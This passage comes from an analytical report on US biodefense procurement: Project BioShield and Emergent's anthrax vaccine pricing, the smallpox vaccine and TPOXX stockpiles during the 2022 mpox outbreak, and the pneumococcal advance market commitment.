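The difference between 39 products and 29 projects is harder to explain. One project may cover two versions of a drug, and the 2024 count included products supported with "related funding," so ASPR may have counted different things in each total. A success rate calculated from either total would be unreliable.

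BARDA's investments, including those outside BioShield, had produced 110 FDA approvals, licenses and clearances by March 2026, up from 86 in January 2024. These are regulatory decisions, and a single product can receive more than one, for instance when the FDA also approves it for children.

In the 2024 breakdown, 22 of the 36 products that started without approval (61%) had gained it. That is about twice the 30% chance that industry experts gave a vaccine at VaxGen's stage, but HHS signed some BioShield contracts when the products were much closer to completion. Nobody knows how many would have reached approval without BioShield. The count also doesn't show how many usable doses the country holds.

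### One buyer, one supplier

If every dose in a stockpile lasts its full shelf life, the yearly cost of replacement is the number of doses times the price per dose, divided by the shelf life in years. In October 2011 the CDC, which then managed the stockpile, signed a contract with Emergent for up to 44.75 million doses of BioThrax over five years, worth up to $1.25 billion (Powers, 2011, *Emergent BioSolutions Lands $1.25B BioThrax Contract*). At the maximum, that is about 9 million doses a year at $28 each, or $250 million a year. With a shelf life of four years, those purchases would keep about 36 million doses in date.

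The stockpile's whole budget was then around half a billion dollars a year, so the 2011 contract was large enough for anthrax vaccine alone to take about half of it. The House Oversight Committee (2021), in a letter to Emergent written with the House subcommittee on the coronavirus crisis, said the vaccine had taken nearly half of the budget through most of the 2010s. *The New York Times* had reported similar figures a month earlier. Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* repeats both "nearly half" and "more than half" from that reporting, so the exact share is uncertain.

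#### The price of BioThrax

Emergent bought the license to the vaccine from the State of Michigan in 1998 for $25 million, when a dose averaged about $3.35. The government was paying about $28 a dose by 2010 and more than $30 by 2021. The committee called the increases unjustified, but it did not yet know what the vaccine cost to make and asked Emergent for that information in the letter. Some of the increase may reflect inflation and investment in the factory.

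A change in 2009 illustrates Emergent's bargaining position. The FDA extended the vaccine's shelf life from three years to four, so the government could replace a quarter of its doses each year instead of a third and would need 25% fewer. To earn the same revenue, Emergent would have to raise its price by a third. It did raise its price, and it also received about $30 million for doses it had already delivered. The longer-lasting doses were worth more to the government, but the government could probably have kept more of the saving if there had been a second supplier.

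In 2001 the United States had pushed down Bayer's price for Cipro by threatening to override its patent. The government could not do the same to Emergent, because no other company had a licensed anthrax vaccine and any replacement would have taken years to develop. In the hold-up problem Kremer and colleagues describe, a buyer forces down the price after a company has built its factory, but a sole supplier can also force up the price for similar reasons.

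#### Costs to the rest of the stockpile

Robert Kadlec, who wrote the 2013 paper on renewing BioShield, ran ASPR under President Trump from 2017 and had consulted for Emergent until 2015. The House committee was investigating whether this relationship had helped the company win contracts. In 2020 the government spent more than $370 million on Emergent's anthrax vaccine, and Kadlec acknowledged that this left less money for other supplies: "If I could spend less on anthrax replenishment, I could buy more N95s."

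The committee went further and blamed Emergent's influence directly for the mask and ventilator shortages of 2020. Kadlec's remark supports the claim that anthrax vaccine crowded out other supplies, but it does not show that officials would have bought enough masks with the money. Officials also had a legitimate reason to buy replacement doses of the vaccine, since earlier doses were expiring and CYFENDUS was not yet ready. In December 2016 federal agencies had arranged to buy up to $1.1 billion of follow-on doses to maintain the stockpile until an expected transition in 2019, as Fitzhugh (2016) reported in BioWorld.

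The US government and Emergent depend on each other. The government is Emergent's largest customer and can decline an option in any year, as it did with a smallpox vaccine in 2022. Having other buyers would make a supplier less fragile, and ASPR has urged foreign governments to buy more. Emergent's 2025 report lists about $56 million of new foreign orders for countermeasures, compared with about $237 million of US government orders for its vaccines and treatments.

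### Yearly budgets after the ten-year fund

Congress still funds BioShield through the annual budgets that replaced the ten-year fund. In 2019 it raised the program's authorization to $7.1 billion over ten years, but according to ASPR's Project BioShield page, it has not appropriated this money. The $7.1 billion is best understood as an upper limit Congress set for itself.

BioShield appears to have received more money per year since Congress switched to yearly budgets. HHS committed about $3.3 billion from the original fund, or about $330 million a year. If ASPR's figure of more than $12 billion by 2024 counts the same kind of spending, Congress provided more than $8 billion from fiscal 2014 onward, or roughly $800 million a year. Part of the increase may be emergency money for particular outbreaks, and BioShield had more finished products to buy by then.

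But companies can no longer see the money in advance, as they could with the original fund. A company that begins work in 2026 can judge future funding only from past budgets and an authorization that Congress has not funded. This uncertainty also helps explain why BARDA relies on options, which let it buy more when the money arrives without owing anything in the years when it does not.

### The July 2026 estimate

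In its latest multiyear budget, published in July 2026, ASPR estimates that HHS needs $66.9 billion in fiscal 2025 through 2029 for countermeasure work ranging from basic research to replacing expired stock. If funding stays at the level the president requested for 2026, HHS would fall $33.5 billion short, about half of the estimated need.

| $ billion, fiscal 2025–2029 | Estimated need | If 2026 funding continues | Gap |
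|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 37.1 | 9.3 | 27.9 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 8.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| NIH | 17.1 | 16.8 | 0.3 |
| CDC | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| FDA | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Total | 66.9 | 33.4 | 33.5 |

For 2027 onward, the agencies based these figures on their own professional judgment and ignored competing priorities. The figures are not a budget request. For BARDA, the estimate jumps from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. The Alliance for Biosecurity (2026), a coalition of companies and laboratories with an interest in larger budgets, asked Congress for about $2.8 billion for BARDA's three programs in 2027. Congress is unlikely to provide anything close to the official estimate when even this group asked for only a fifth of it. Prashant Yadav, a countermeasure expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, criticized the document for lacking a cohesive plan, according to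 CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*.

The stockpile's gap is smaller but harder to dismiss, because much of it comes from products BARDA has already paid to develop. ASPR expects up to 13 products to move from BioShield to the stockpile's budget by 2029. Two antitoxins, for anthrax and botulism, moved in 2025. The others include smallpox and Ebola products, the anthrax vaccine CYFENDUS, a burn dressing and two drugs for radiation injury.

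ASPR's multiyear budget gives two costs for these products. The text puts "transition and replenishment" at $854 million, but the table below it totals $2,808.2 million, and ASPR does not explain the difference. The table is more convincing because its 13 lines add up to its total, and its 2025 entries for botulism antitoxin and CYFENDUS ($62.4 million and $30 million) match the orders Emergent reported for that year.

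According to the table, replacing the 13 products would cost $947 million in 2029. The president requested $750 million for the entire stockpile in 2026. Even the lower total of $854 million, spread over five years, would take more than a fifth of a budget that size each year. ASPR warns that without more money, products with no commercial market "may be lost," along with what the government spent to develop them.

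### Products for more than one threat

Buying products that hospitals also use can reduce the replacement bill. The two radiation drugs on ASPR's list, Leukine and Neulasta, already treat cancer patients whose white blood cell counts have fallen. BARDA has also used BioShield money to buy $37 million of cefiderocol, an antibiotic for drug-resistant infections that could treat some biological threats, according to CIDRAP's *BARDA places first order for cefiderocol for resistant infections, biothreats*. A manufacturer with ordinary customers can keep its factory running between government orders and may be able to rotate the stock, as Bayer agreed to do with Cipro.

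Another approach is to develop a single product that works against several threats. Suppose the hypothetical product protects against five unrelated threats, each with a 1% chance of causing an attack in any year. The chance of at least one attack in ten years rises from 9.6% to about 39%. With a margin of $5 billion from the first attack, a finished product is worth about $2 billion to the firm. That is almost exactly what the firm needs to break even, so it would hardly need a purchase promise. In practice, a broad drug may be harder to develop and work less well against each disease, so its chance of success may be lower.

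ASPR now favors this approach. About 65% of the $66.9 billion would go to emerging infectious diseases and to products or technologies that work against multiple threats. The multi-threat portfolio accounts for $22.5 billion, compared with about $7 billion for anthrax, botulism, smallpox and the Ebola and Marburg family of viruses combined. That portfolio includes drugs that treat a syndrome regardless of its cause, tests that can identify an unknown microbe, and vaccine platforms that manufacturers can adapt to a new virus. But HHS has cancelled contracts for mRNA vaccines, which are among the most adaptable platforms.

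BioShield's purchasing rules have not kept up with this shift. BARDA can still spend BioShield money only on threats with a material threat determination. According to the multiyear budget, BARDA's current funding does not allow it to buy products for other emerging diseases. A company developing a broad antiviral can win development funding but has no comparable promise of a buyer unless the drug also works against a threat with that determination.

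BARDA launched the SMART Antiviral Prize in 2026 to fund early work on antivirals that are effective against several viruses in the same family. In August, ASPR (2026) announced nine winners of the first stage and raised the total prize money from $100 million to $150 million. Six teams are working on the family that includes dengue, Zika and West Nile, and three on the family that includes chikungunya. No approved broad-spectrum drug exists for either family. Each team receives $2.5 million to turn a promising compound into a more developed drug candidate. The next stage will offer up to $52.5 million in milestone payments.

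Despite its name, the prize pays for early steps in development, not for a finished drug. At that stage $2.5 million can support a university laboratory, and seven of the nine winners are universities, research institutes or hospitals. Most of them would need a company to take a candidate through large trials, which cost far more than the whole prize fund. ASPR did not announce a purchase commitment to attract such a company.

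The supply of early research is also becoming less certain. NIAID, which funded the first work on VaxGen's vaccine, has dropped biodefense and pandemic preparedness as one of its main research areas, so ASPR acknowledges that its estimate for NIH is too high. *DOW, NIH Sign Agreement on Medical Countermeasures* (Edwards, September 2026) reports an arrangement that partly bypasses BARDA. Under the Department of War's *Interagency Agreement*, NIH will transfer money to the department (formerly the Department of Defense), which will award contracts for the advanced development of drugs, diagnostics and protective equipment. The agreement does not list vaccines among the products to develop, and either side can end it with 180 days' notice.

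## Smallpox countermeasures and the 2022 mpox outbreak

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but US officials still worried that terrorists might obtain the virus, which the Soviet Union had made in large quantities during the Cold War. BioShield therefore paid for a new smallpox vaccine, now called JYNNEOS, and an antiviral drug, TPOXX. In May 2022 mpox, then known as monkeypox, began spreading through Europe and the Americas. The mpox virus belongs to the same family as the smallpox virus, so health officials turned to both products.

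### Buying for a disease with no patients

By 2007 HHS held enough conventional smallpox vaccine for the whole US population. That vaccine contains a live virus that multiplies in the body, and it can be dangerous for people with weak immune systems, about 10 million Americans by HHS's estimate. CIDRAP's *Danish firm wins US contract for new smallpox vaccine* (2007) describes the BioShield contract that HHS awarded to Bavarian Nordic that June. HHS agreed to pay $500 million for 20 million doses of a vaccine whose virus cannot multiply in people, enough to give each of those 10 million the required two doses.

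Bavarian Nordic's contract came six months after HHS gave up on VaxGen, and its terms were more generous. The company could collect $150 million in advance and milestone payments before delivery, including $125 million in 2007 and 2008. Its vaccine was also further along than VaxGen's, having already been tested in about 1,500 people. BioCentury's *Bavarian Nordic, U.S. Department of Health and Human Services infectious news* (2013) reports that by November 2013 the company had delivered all 20 million doses, and BARDA had signed another contract, worth up to $228 million, for 8 million more to maintain the stock.

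The TPOXX purchase followed in May 2011, when HHS announced a five-year, $433 million contract with SIGA Technologies of New York for late-stage development and 1.7 million courses of treatment (*BARDA supports first Project BioShield contract for smallpox drug*, 2011). HHS estimated that at least that many people could need the drug after an attack.

The FDA approved TPOXX capsules in July 2018 under the Animal Rule. The evidence was four studies in monkeys given lethal infections and safety data from 359 healthy adults, according to *From neglected to notoriety*, a review of mpox research. Two months later BARDA agreed to pay up to $629 million more, mainly to maintain the stockpile of 1.7 million courses (Faulkner, 2018, *Siga lands $629m BARDA contract to stockpile smallpox treatment*).

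### What the United States held in May 2022

The first version of JYNNEOS was a frozen liquid that lasted about three years. To keep 20 million unexpired doses, the government would have had to buy about 6.7 million a year. At the 2013 contract's maximum price of $28.50 a dose, that comes to $190 million a year, most of what remained in the stockpile's budget after anthrax vaccine. The 8 million doses in the 2013 contract covered little more than one year of replacement.

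BARDA chose to wait for a freeze-dried version with a longer shelf life. Meanwhile it bought the vaccine in bulk, to be stored frozen in Denmark until Bavarian Nordic could put it into vials. The company's announcement *Bavarian Nordic Initiates Phase 3 Trial of Freeze-dried MVA-BN® Smallpox Vaccine* put the value of this bulk vaccine at $333 million by the end of 2019. The earlier doses had all expired by 2017. News reports gave the loss as either 20 million or 28 million doses. The 28 million is the total that Bavarian Nordic delivered over the years, and the 20 million is the stock that the government meant to hold at any one time.

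In 2020 the government ordered 1.4 million more of the frozen liquid doses, which also stayed in Denmark. *The world had a head start with monkeypox vaccines* (Lambert, 2022) describes that order and the much larger supply of ACAM2000, the conventional vaccine. About six in 1,000 people who receive ACAM2000 develop heart inflammation, a risk that doctors might accept to prevent smallpox but not mpox, which is much less deadly. The vaccine can also harm people with HIV, who made up about a third of mpox cases.

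GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024) gives the number of usable JYNNEOS doses in the stockpile when the outbreak reached the United States. Bavarian Nordic's slides for the National Academies' *Current State of Research Development & Stockpiling of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2023) give the amounts in Denmark.

| Vaccine in May 2022 | Doses | Obstacle to using it against mpox |
|---|---|---|
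| JYNNEOS in the US stockpile, in date | 2,400 | Reserved for laboratory workers and CDC staff |
| JYNNEOS in vials in Denmark | 1.4 million | The FDA had not yet cleared the plant that filled most of them |
| JYNNEOS in bulk in Denmark | About 15 million | The company still had to fill the vials, which took months |
| Earlier JYNNEOS deliveries | 28 million | Expired |
| ACAM2000 | About 100 million | Side effects, especially for people with HIV |

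### From the first case to wide supply

HHS later estimated that it needed 3.5 million doses of JYNNEOS to protect the people at highest risk. The vaccine became more or less widely available about three months after the first US case.

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 18 | Doctors identify the first US case, in Massachusetts |
| Next few days | ASPR sends for 72,000 finished doses from Denmark |
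| May 23 | HHS lets about 215,000 of its finished doses go to Europe |
| June 10 | ASPR first orders vials filled from the bulk supply, for 500,000 doses |
| July 1 and 15 | HHS orders 2.5 million doses on each date |
| July 27 | The FDA approves the new filling plant, which frees 786,000 doses |
| Early August | US cases peak, and HHS declares a public health emergency on August 4 |
| August 9 | HHS clears the way for the FDA to authorize a smaller dose |
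| August 22 | HHS opens orders for 1.8 million more doses |

The original shortage came from funding decisions. Officials blamed budget limits and the switch to the freeze-dried vaccine for their failure to replace the expired doses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Delivery issues curb monkeypox vaccine supply*. But HHS spent nearly $5 billion on countermeasures from 2015 through 2021, excluding Covid-19 money, and most of it went to anthrax and smallpox, according to HSToday's *GAO*. The government chose to spend that money on things other than replacing the expired doses, including the bulk vaccine.

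The FDA inspection caused the clearest delay after the outbreak began. The early shipments came from a plant the FDA had already cleared, but Bavarian Nordic had filled 786,000 doses at a new plant that still needed inspection. HHS said it had moved the inspection forward from the fall, according to CIDRAP's *Monkeypox epidemic control hinging on scarce vaccines*, and the FDA approved the plant 70 days after the first US case. Reason's *The Feds Monkey Around With Monkeypox* criticized the agency for insisting on its own inspection. The earlier planning seems more to blame, since the government had bought finished doses without arranging for the FDA to clear the plant soon afterwards.

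The delay in getting the freeze-dried vaccine was also partly due to the wait for regulatory approval, but the government had made the situation worse by letting the older doses run out first.

HHS was also slow to have its bulk vaccine put into vials. Lee reported in *US waited to order the preparation of bulk stocks of monkeypox vaccine* that ASPR placed its first filling order 23 days after the first case, when the country had fewer than 50 confirmed cases. An HHS spokesperson said that "once you remove it from bulk, you lose years of shelf life." By then Bavarian Nordic had taken on other customers and could not do the work for months, according to *New York Times* reporting quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many times are we going to make this kind of mistake?* (2022). HHS expected the first of these doses in September or October. An order on May 18 might have secured an earlier place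 in the queue, but the doses would probably still have missed the August peak.

The decision to let 215,000 doses go to Europe looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. According to the Washington Examiner's *How badly did Biden botch monkeypox response?*, the United States had eight confirmed cases, and the FDA had not yet certified the plant. European cities already had large outbreaks.

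Officials were also reluctant to use a smallpox stockpile against another disease. HHS told GAO that it had intended its limited JYNNEOS supply for a bioterrorist attack or similar incident, or for certain people at high risk, and that this contributed to the delay. The concern about shelf life reflected the same priority, because vaccine put into vials for mpox would no longer be available in bulk for a smallpox attack.

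The FDA eased the shortage by allowing health workers to inject a smaller dose into the skin, 0.1 milliliters instead of 0.5, so a vial could supply up to five people. RAPS, a publication for regulatory professionals, reported that the decision drew on a 2015 study and that HHS had shipped about 620,000 of its 1.1 million doses by the time of the decision. The remaining 480,000 vials could supply up to 2.4 million smaller doses. Local officials complained to GAO that the vaccine arrived without the special needles and syringes that the new method required.

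### How well the vaccine worked

The FDA had approved JYNNEOS against both smallpox and mpox in 2019, before anyone could measure how well it prevented either disease in people. Bavarian Nordic had shown that the vaccine protected animals and produced an immune response at least comparable to ACAM2000's.

The outbreak provided better evidence that the vaccine works against mpox. Bavarian Nordic's slides for the National Academies summarize 12 observational studies, in which two doses reduced the risk of disease by 66–90% and one dose by 36–89%. The company has an interest in these results, and people who seek out a vaccine may differ from those who do not. Still, even the lowest two-dose estimate is substantial. Nobody can run the same kind of study for smallpox, but the vaccine's success against a related virus makes the immune-response evidence more convincing.

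### The TPOXX trials

TPOXX did not pass the same test. The FDA had approved the drug only for smallpox, so doctors had to give it to mpox patients under a research protocol that required registration and a set of forms for each patient. CDC later cut the paperwork to two forms totaling six pages. With thousands of mpox patients worldwide, researchers could test the drug properly, and they ran four randomized, placebo-controlled trials.

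PALM007 enrolled 597 patients with clade I mpox, the more severe form of the disease, in the Democratic Republic of Congo between October 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 295 received the drug, known generically as tecovirimat, and 302 received a placebo. Neither the patients nor the doctors knew who received which. Skin lesions resolved in a median of seven days with the drug and eight with the placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the two groups healed, was 1.13 in the drug's favor, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.31. Because that interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, the trial could not rule out that the drug had no effect.

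The STOMP trial, reported in *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), tested the drug in clade II mpox, the milder form behind the 2022 outbreak. Researchers randomly assigned 412 adults in several countries to the drug or a placebo in a 2:1 ratio. The main analysis covered the 336 who had confirmed mpox and active lesions. By day 29, the illness had resolved in 83% of the drug group and 84% of the placebo group, with a hazard ratio of 0.98. The drug also made no substantial difference to pain or to the rate at which patients cleared the virus. The researchers stopped enrolling in December 2024, after an interim analysis showed no benefit.

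The other two trials, UNITY and PLATINUM-UK, also failed to show faster healing. In March 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended that doctors stop using the drug for mpox, and the European Commission has since made a final decision on the restriction. The EMA left the smallpox approval in place.

### What the trials imply about smallpox

EMA's argument for keeping the smallpox approval rests partly on timing. In one of the original experiments, researchers injected monkeys with monkeypox virus. Of the animals first treated on day 4, 83% survived, compared with 50% of those first treated on day 6 and none of those left untreated. Patients in the human trials began treatment an average of six to nine days after their symptoms started, so the drug may have come too late.

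If the drug failed against mpox because patients were treated too late, it would have the same problem in a smallpox attack. HHS said in 2011 that it was developing the drug to treat people who already had symptoms, but doctors would have to reach smallpox patients very early or treat exposed people before they fell ill. The PALM007 results lend little support to this explanation. Patients who began treatment within seven days of their first symptoms had a hazard ratio of 1.16 (interval 0.98 to 1.37), barely different from the overall result.

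A better reason for caution is that the animal studies tested whether the drug prevented death, whereas the human trials mainly tested whether it healed lesions sooner. Only 1.7% of the PALM007 patients died, or about ten people. Even a drug that halved the death rate would have saved too few of them for researchers to distinguish the effect from chance. Smallpox kills about 30% of the people it infects, so about 180 people would die in a group of untreated smallpox patients the same size. A drug that limits the virus in an overwhelming infection might also do little for someone who is already recovering from a mild one.

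But the trials do weaken the case for the drug. The monkey studies used the virus that causes mpox in people, so they modeled mpox more closely than smallpox. Researchers saw a large benefit in monkeys but no clear benefit in patients, which is a reason to doubt that the monkey results are strong evidence about smallpox.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the mpox trials a planner put the chance that TPOXX reduces smallpox deaths at 70%. If the drug does reduce them, there is perhaps a 50% chance that mpox trials would still show no faster healing. If it does not, that chance is perhaps 95%. The negative results then lower the planner's estimate from 70% to about 55%. Other assumptions would give other answers, but the estimate should fall, though not to zero.

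The drug remains largely untested in the people most likely to benefit from it. *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* (Sofos, Pana and Drikakis, 2026) notes that the trials provide little evidence about patients with advanced HIV, other immune disorders or pregnancy. Doctors have also reported drug-resistant virus in patients with advanced HIV after long treatment. A purchaser that relies on animal evidence could agree on trial plans before the next related outbreak, including plans for these patients. PALM007 did not enroll its first patient until two months after US cases had peaked.

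### Was the money well spent?

Bavarian Nordic puts US investment in JYNNEOS at about $2 billion. Because of that investment, the country had a licensed vaccine, a factory, and enough bulk vaccine for millions of doses when mpox arrived. The company had supplied 15 million doses to more than 70 countries by the end of 2023. Without the smallpox program, governments would have had to choose between using ACAM2000 and waiting years for a safer vaccine. The US originally bought JYNNEOS to protect people with weak immune systems, and that protection also mattered a great deal in an outbreak that disproportionately affected people with HIV.

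The expiry of 28 million doses does not mean the purchase was a mistake, because a smallpox stockpile is insurance against an outbreak that may never happen. The mistake was to let almost all the usable doses expire before the replacement was ready.

A much smaller stock would have covered the gap. Keeping 3.5 million finished doses with a three-year shelf life means replacing about 1.2 million a year, which would have cost about $33 million annually at the 2013 price, compared with $190 million for the full 20 million. Officials could not have known that mpox would require 3.5 million doses, but a reserve that size would also have given them doses to use in a smallpox attack while the company filled more vials.

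Even the existing doses might have made a large difference if the government had been able to use them sooner. According to Lambert, the epidemiologist Alyssa Bilinski and her colleagues estimated that nearly 500,000 men were at highest risk and that vaccinating 25% to 50% of them could stop the outbreak's exponential growth. That is 125,000 to 250,000 people, who would need at most 500,000 doses at two doses each. The 786,000 doses waiting for the FDA's inspection would have been enough if the estimate was right and health departments could have found the right people. Finding them would have been difficult, because local clinics were short of staff and appointments went first to people with the time and technical skill to book them.

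The stockpile also did not help the countries where mpox had circulated for decades. In 2017, around the time the last US doses expired, Nigerian scientists noticed that the disease was spreading in a new way. Sending JYNNEOS then would have been difficult because it did not yet have FDA approval. But the strain behind the 2022 outbreak descended from the one in Nigeria, and African countries had still received no vaccine by August 2022.

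### The freeze-dried vaccine

The FDA approved the freeze-dried version of JYNNEOS in March 2025, mainly because it produced immune responses comparable to those from the frozen liquid. The new version is easier to transport and store. In May 2025 BARDA placed a $143.6 million order, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *US exercises $144M option for freeze-dried mpox vaccine supply* (2025). Pharmaceutical Technology reported that part of the money was an extra payment, due once Bavarian Nordic had demonstrated the freeze-dried version's longer shelf life. The contract therefore rewarded the company for making a product that needs replacing less often.

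BARDA has since exercised another $97 million of options. Pharma Manufacturing's *Bavarian Nordic secures $97M BARDA order for freeze-dried smallpox vaccine* reports that the options cover the rest of an order for 11.5 million doses, due in 2027, and more bulk vaccine to replace what the mpox response used. The 11.5 million doses would protect 5.75 million people, just over half of the 10 million HHS had in mind in 2007.

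The longer shelf life reduces the cost of maintaining the stock but does not eliminate it. ASPR plans to move JYNNEOS to the stockpile's budget in fiscal 2027, at $120 million a year, and expects to spend $72.3 million a year on TPOXX capsules starting that same year. It expects an intravenous version of TPOXX to add $24 million a year from 2028. Together the three would take about 29% of a stockpile budget the size of the president's 2026 request. ASPR has already reduced its estimate for JYNNEOS, as it did for CYFENDUS.

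Bavarian Nordic now has customers besides the US government. JYNNEOS sells commercially in the United States for nearly $300 a dose, according to *Barriers surround mpox vaccine access* in Becker's Hospital Review, and other countries have bought it for mpox. In an outbreak, though, those countries' orders can fill the company's production lines, as the United States found in 2022.

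## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

An advance market commitment (AMC) is open to any qualifying supplier, unlike BioShield's contracts, which went to companies the US government had chosen. Donors set up the first AMC for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. When they made their pledge in 2007, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries every year.

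Unlike anthrax or smallpox, pneumococcal disease affected many people, but most of them lived in countries that could not afford the vaccine. The American company Wyeth began selling Prevnar, a vaccine against seven strains of the bacterium, in 2000. Snyder, Begor and Berndt, in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2011), counted nine years between the vaccine's launch in rich countries and its first use in a country eligible for help from Gavi. Gavi is a partnership of governments, foundations and vaccine makers that pays for vaccines in low-income countries.

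### From malaria to pneumococcus

In 2000, the economist Michael Kremer proposed purchase commitments for vaccines against malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, none of which had an effective vaccine. He argued in *Creating Markets for New Vaccines Part II* that clear rules on eligibility and price would do more to make a sponsor's promise credible than putting the funds in a separate account.

In 2003 the Center for Global Development set up a working group of economists, lawyers and health experts to turn the idea into a contract. Malaria still attracted most of the interest. Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, promised in November 2004 that his government would join other donors in buying a malaria vaccine if anyone developed one, according to *Advanced Markets for a Malaria Vaccine*. In April 2005 the working group published *Making Markets for Vaccines*, with draft contracts attached.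 The working group recommended $3 billion for each disease whose vaccines were at an early stage, and estimated that this would save a year of life for less than $15. Two months later the G7 finance ministers agreed that such commitments could be a powerful incentive, according to the center's *Advance Market Commitment*.

The donors nevertheless chose pneumococcus for their pilot in 2006. Snyder and colleagues say they did so because pneumococcus killed more young children than any other vaccine-preventable disease and because the donors could expect results quickly. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, already had new vaccines in late trials. GSK's covered ten strains and Wyeth's thirteen. The strains they added are relatively rare in rich countries but cause 12–25% of serious pneumococcal infections in poor ones.

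Because these vaccines were already late in development, the pilot mainly tested whether companies would build enough factory capacity to supply poor countries. The donors still listed faster development among their official goals.

In February 2007 the Gates Foundation and the governments of Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the United Kingdom pledged $1.5 billion, half of what the working group had proposed for a disease whose vaccines were still in early development. UNICEF, which buys vaccines for Gavi, signed the first contracts in March 2010, and the first doses went to Kenya that September.

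### How the contract paid

1. The donors signed legally binding pledges, and the World Bank collected the money.
2. A product profile set minimum requirements, such as which strains a vaccine had to cover. An independent committee decided whether each vaccine met them.
3. UNICEF invited offers. Each company stated how many doses a year it would supply for ten years, at a long-run price (the tail price) of no more than $3.50.
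4. Each company received a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to its offer. Gavi's target was 200 million doses a year, so an offer of 20 million earned a tenth of the fund.
5. UNICEF paid $7.00 for each early dose, made up of the tail price and a top-up from the donors' fund. Once a company had used up its share of the fund, it had to keep supplying at the tail price until the ten years ended.

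The poorest countries paid 20 cents of the tail price, and Gavi paid the rest from its general budget. Countries that were phasing out of Gavi's support paid more each year.

GSK's first contract, whose terms appear in Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, shows what this meant for a company.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fund | 30 million ÷ 200 million doses a year | 15% |
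| Top-up money | 15% × $1.5 billion | $225 million |
| Doses over ten years | 30 million × 10 | 300 million |
| Doses with a top-up | $225 million ÷ $3.50 | About 64 million |
| Doses at the tail price alone | 300 million − 64 million | About 236 million |
| Maximum revenue | 300 million × $3.50 + $225 million | $1.275 billion |
| Average price | $1.275 billion ÷ 300 million | $4.25 |

At full supply, the top-up would run out after just over two years. GSK would therefore recover its investment early, although the subsidy averaged only 75 cents a dose over the whole contract.

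The top-up averaged 75 cents a dose for every company, because $1.5 billion was spread over 2 billion doses. When the Serum Institute of India joined in 2020, it offered a tail price of $2.00. Its early doses still sold for $7.00, so the top-up on each was $5.00. Its $75 million share covered 15 million of its 100 million doses, and its average price was $2.75. A company that bid a lower tail price could collect its top-up sooner, but the total did not change.

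The rule that tied each company's share to its capacity was a late addition. Kremer and his co-authors had shown why a single supplier would otherwise have no reason to build a large factory, and Snyder and colleagues estimated the size of the effect. In their model, a single company supplied all 200 million doses a year under the rule. Without the rule it supplied only 55 million, and the net benefit to society fell from $9.1 billion to $1.7 billion. Two companies competing for the fund supplied 187 million doses without the rule, and with three companies the rule made no difference.

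The rule could also backfire. When Snyder and colleagues raised the cost of capacity in their model from $4 to $10 per yearly dose, which they called an extreme case, the company refused the proportional contract and supplied nothing. Without the rule, it still supplied 32 million doses. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, because the researchers chose round numbers for illustration and two of the three had advised on the commitment.

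### The money the donors had not pledged

The donors' $1.5 billion pledge was the smaller part of the cost. At $3.50 each, 2 billion doses cost $7 billion. Snyder and colleagues calculated that after countries' own payments Gavi would have to find $6.3 billion, about four times the donors' pledge. In 2019 Gavi sent UNICEF $448 million for the vaccine, $74 million of it from the AMC fund, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for that year.

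Nobody had promised the companies this larger sum. They had to supply doses up to their commitments if countries asked for them, but Gavi could buy fewer. UNICEF guaranteed to buy 20% of the yearly commitment in a contract's first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. For GSK's first contract, these guarantees totaled 13.5 million doses out of 300 million.

Even a small guarantee can change a company's decision. Snyder and colleagues modeled a company that faces equal odds of full demand and no demand. Capacity for 200 million doses costs it $800 million, and the tail price only covers the cost of making each dose, so its whole return comes from the top-up. The top-up totals $1.5 billion at full demand, so the expected return is $750 million, ignoring interest, and the company refuses. UNICEF's guarantee would cover 90 million doses. If UNICEF pays $7.00 for each, the company earns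 $315 million above its production costs even when there is no other demand. This adds about $158 million to the expected return, and the company accepts. However, the example was close to break-even without the guarantee, and a company with much higher costs would still have refused.

Dalberg's *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), an evaluation for Gavi, judged the guarantees relatively weak in financial and legal terms, because payment depended on countries' demand and on Gavi's future fundraising. Three of the four registered manufacturers agreed that the donors' binding pledges had been essential, but all three wanted firmer commitments in future, such as guaranteed purchases. Kremer had expected clear rules to matter more than money set aside in advance, but companies still worried about the money even though the rules were clear.

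VaxGen had a stronger promise in one respect, since HHS had committed to buy its whole order. But Gavi's suppliers could expect a new group of infants to need vaccination every year, and they already had customers in rich countries.

### Doses, children and deaths

| Year | Doses bought (millions) | Countries using the vaccines | Coverage in Gavi countries | Children vaccinated to date (millions) |
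|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7 | 1 | 1% | 0.4 |
| 2012 | 58 | 24 | 9% | 10 |
| 2014 | 100 | 46 | 28% | 46 |
| 2016 | 164 | 57 | 43% | 110 |
| 2018 | 149 | 59 | 48% | 184 |

These figures are from Gavi's annual report, which projected that 225 million children would have been vaccinated by the end of 2019. By then, 60 of the 73 eligible countries used the vaccines. Coverage stayed below half mainly because of India, which has more children than any other Gavi country but did not adopt the vaccine until 2017 and then used it in only five states.

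Large gaps in coverage remain. Stop Pneumonia's *Pneumococcal Vaccine Scorecard* (2025) lists 20 countries that could save another 120,000 children by raising coverage to 90% by 2030. Thirteen of them qualify for Gavi's help. Guinea, Egypt, China and Viet Nam had not yet introduced the vaccine.

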